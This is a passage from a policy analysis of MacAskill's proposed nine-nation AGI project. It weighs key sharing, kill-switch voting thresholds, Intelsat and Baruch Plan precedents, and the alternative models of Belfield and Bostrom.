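The most practical option is confidential computing, the processor-level encryption that RAND's experts recommended. Each founder's computer could check that the processor was genuine and running the agreed software before releasing its share of the key. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that this encryption slowed typical language-model queries by less than 10%. But the founders would have to trust both the American company that designs the chips and the government that hosts them. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, the researchers could make unprotected AI work appear to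 be protected. Confidential computing would help against thieves without physical access to the hardware, but it would only weakly restrain the host country, which has that access.

### Who could press the switch

MacAskill's other protection is a set of kill switches in the data centres, to which the leaders of all nine founders would have access. He does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone or several would have to agree. The switches are there in case the United States seizes the project, so they would be useless if using them required American consent. But if any founder could act alone, each of the nine could trigger a switch by mistake or use the threat of doing so as blackmail.

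Suppose each of the nine states had a 2% chance a year of using a switch without good reason. The table compares this risk with the chance that the switches would work if the United States seized the project, first if each of the other eight founders were 80% likely to act, and then if fear of losing American protection cut this to 30%.

| Founders who must act | Needless shutdown in a year | Works if allies are 80% likely to act | Works if allies are 30% likely to act |
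|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 16.6% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Any two | 1.3% | 99.99% | 74% |
| Any three | 0.06% | 99.9% | 45% |

If the allies are reasonably brave, requiring two or three founders to agree to a shutdown prevents nearly all needless shutdowns with little loss of protection, but if they are timid, each extra founder required makes the protection much less reliable. Requiring two looks like a reasonable compromise, but only if the treaty specifies that number.

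A switch must also work when the host doesn't want it to. Half of the computing would be in the United States, and a government that meant to take over could cut the cables first. Chips that needed regular signatures from the founders to keep running, like those in Buterin's plan, would resist this better than chips that ran until they received an order to stop.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. He offers a variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time. No founder could then shut down the whole project by mistake or in anger. But a founder with 2% of the chips could remove only 2% of the project's capacity. If the eight allies together owned half of the chips and destroyed that half, the United States would still have the rest.

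### How Intelsat shared control

MacAskill took the plan's voting system from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and chose to involve its allies. The project moved quickly even with several governments on its committee. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent.

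The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But the text in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) listed 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and launches, that needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, rather than two-thirds of the votes. The United States could never meet this condition alone, whatever its share. MacAskill's draft treaty could adopt the same formula and remove the problem of the 52 votes out of 77.

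Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee did not agree within 60 days, the requirement for several of these matters fell to 8.5 votes, which those three countries could supply, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it.

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This unanimity shows that the members could work together, but it doesn't show how much influence the allies had, because members gain little by proposing what the largest member can block. COMSAT, the American company that held the country's votes, also managed the satellites. Abbott Washburn, who later negotiated for the United States, recalled in an interview on Comsat History that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States".

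The allies had accepted these terms because the agreement promised new negotiations within a few years. In *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, American officials proposed to cap any member at 50% of the votes and require two-thirds for all substantive decisions, which would have preserved an American veto. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a State Department paper, Doyle and Miller (1968) concluded that the Europeans would never agree to a permanent veto, and suggested a rule that no two members could block a decision. They thought the United States would lose little under this rule, because it could almost certainly find two other members to side with it.

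The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its voting rules, in JAXA's *Article IX*, capped every member at 40% of the votes. A decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could still block the first route alone, but needed three other governors to block the second.

MacAskill's plan likewise promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. But the United States gave up power in Intelsat when it expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to give up power if AI makes its lead grow.

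Intelsat's members also had a physical check that the AI project would lack. Each could own the ground stations on its territory, and a satellite link to a country was useless without one, but a data centre in Texas needs no foreign equipment to keep running. When Congress later considered a law on privatising Intelsat, the organisation's board began arbitration and warned that the United States might be expelled, according to SpaceNews. Arbitration and expulsion suit a dispute over satellites, but they may come too late against a state that has seized a superintelligent AI.

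### The veto in the Baruch Plan

An earlier attempt to share a dangerous technology failed partly because states disagreed over who could block punishment. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to avoid it.

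The Soviet Union rejected this. It wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while Baruch wanted working controls first. The Soviet Union also expected the American side to win most votes in any international body. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

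Both sides had a reasonable point. The rules don't bind a state that can veto its own punishment, but without a veto, a state has to trust the other voters. To Moscow, ten votes from countries friendly to Washington did not look like ten independent votes.

MacAskill's plan resolves the dispute in favour of the strongest member. Enforcement is a major decision, and the other states could have at most 48% of the votes, so they could not formally punish the United States without its consent. The treaty could bar an accused state from voting on its own case, but the United States might then refuse to sign. China would face the Soviet Union's problem, since it could buy equity but would hold no share of the weights.

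### Deadlock, theft and dependence

Critics of international projects often expect deadlock. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks consensus, one vote per state and weighted voting all risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill responds by proposing to give other countries influence over only a few decisions and leave daily management to the Americans.

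The arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose each founder independently opposes a sound proposal 10% of the time, and the United States has enough votes to meet the two-thirds requirement by itself. Under the summary's rule, the project would reject 10.5% of sound proposals, with 10 percentage points due to the American veto alone. The other eight governments would add little deadlock unless they tended to refuse together.

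Theft is a more serious problem. Dividing a stored key makes theft harder, but working data centres in several countries make it easier, because each may hold a complete copy of the weights. If each of four sites had an independent 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3.9% a year. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, though he adds that several of the other spies were American.

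Two replies are partly convincing. The Five Eyes already share very sensitive intelligence, and a participant in the forum discussion *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that countries inside the project would have less reason to build their own frontier AI. The project could also run its most dangerous models at one site and weaker models at the others. But that site would probably be in the United States, which would remove much of the protection against an American takeover.

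The partners' dependence on the United States is the hardest objection to answer. The United States needs the cooperation of five of its eight partners to decrypt the weights, so the threshold offers little protection unless most of them can resist American pressure. If each partner had an independent 20% chance of giving in, the United States would get the five it needs about 1% of the time. That rises to 36% if each partner's chance is 50%, and to 81% if it is 70%.

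The allies have some power of their own. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and Forethought notes that the United States depends on its partners more for AI than it did for satellites. But withholding supplies would take effect slowly, because chips already in American data centres would keep running. The allies' power is most useful before the treaty is signed, when they could insist on the six-founder rule and a clear right to use the switches.

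### Two plans without shared keys

Belfield proposes a partnership, modelled partly on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies would share the cost of training frontier models with private companies. The American government would make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no formal vote but could withdraw if they objected. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

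Bostrom, who proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, suggests a different arrangement in his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by their government and sell shares to investors around the world, with safeguards against expropriation. Foreign shareholders would get part of the profits and some influence.

| | MacAskill | Belfield | Bostrom |
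|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | States, by weighted vote | The American government | Companies, within government rules |
| What foreigners hold | Votes, key shares, access to switches | Money and resources they can withdraw | Company shares |
| Where the computers are | Half in the United States | The United States | Wherever the companies build |
| Main foreign remedy | Refuse consent or use a switch | Leave | Vote, sell or sue |

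Neither alternative requires a foreign government's consent before a model runs, so by the measure used for the other systems, foreign governments add no keys. Belfield argues that consultation still helps, because the United States would have to share evidence with its partners and a secret first strike would be harder to organise. Both plans would also be easier to set up than the nine-state project. Bostrom's needs no new treaty, which matters if AGI is close.

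MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. He no longer plans to develop the idea, but published it in case a sudden political change makes governments want such a project quickly. They might well then copy the nearest available draft, including a voting rule that one state could satisfy alone.
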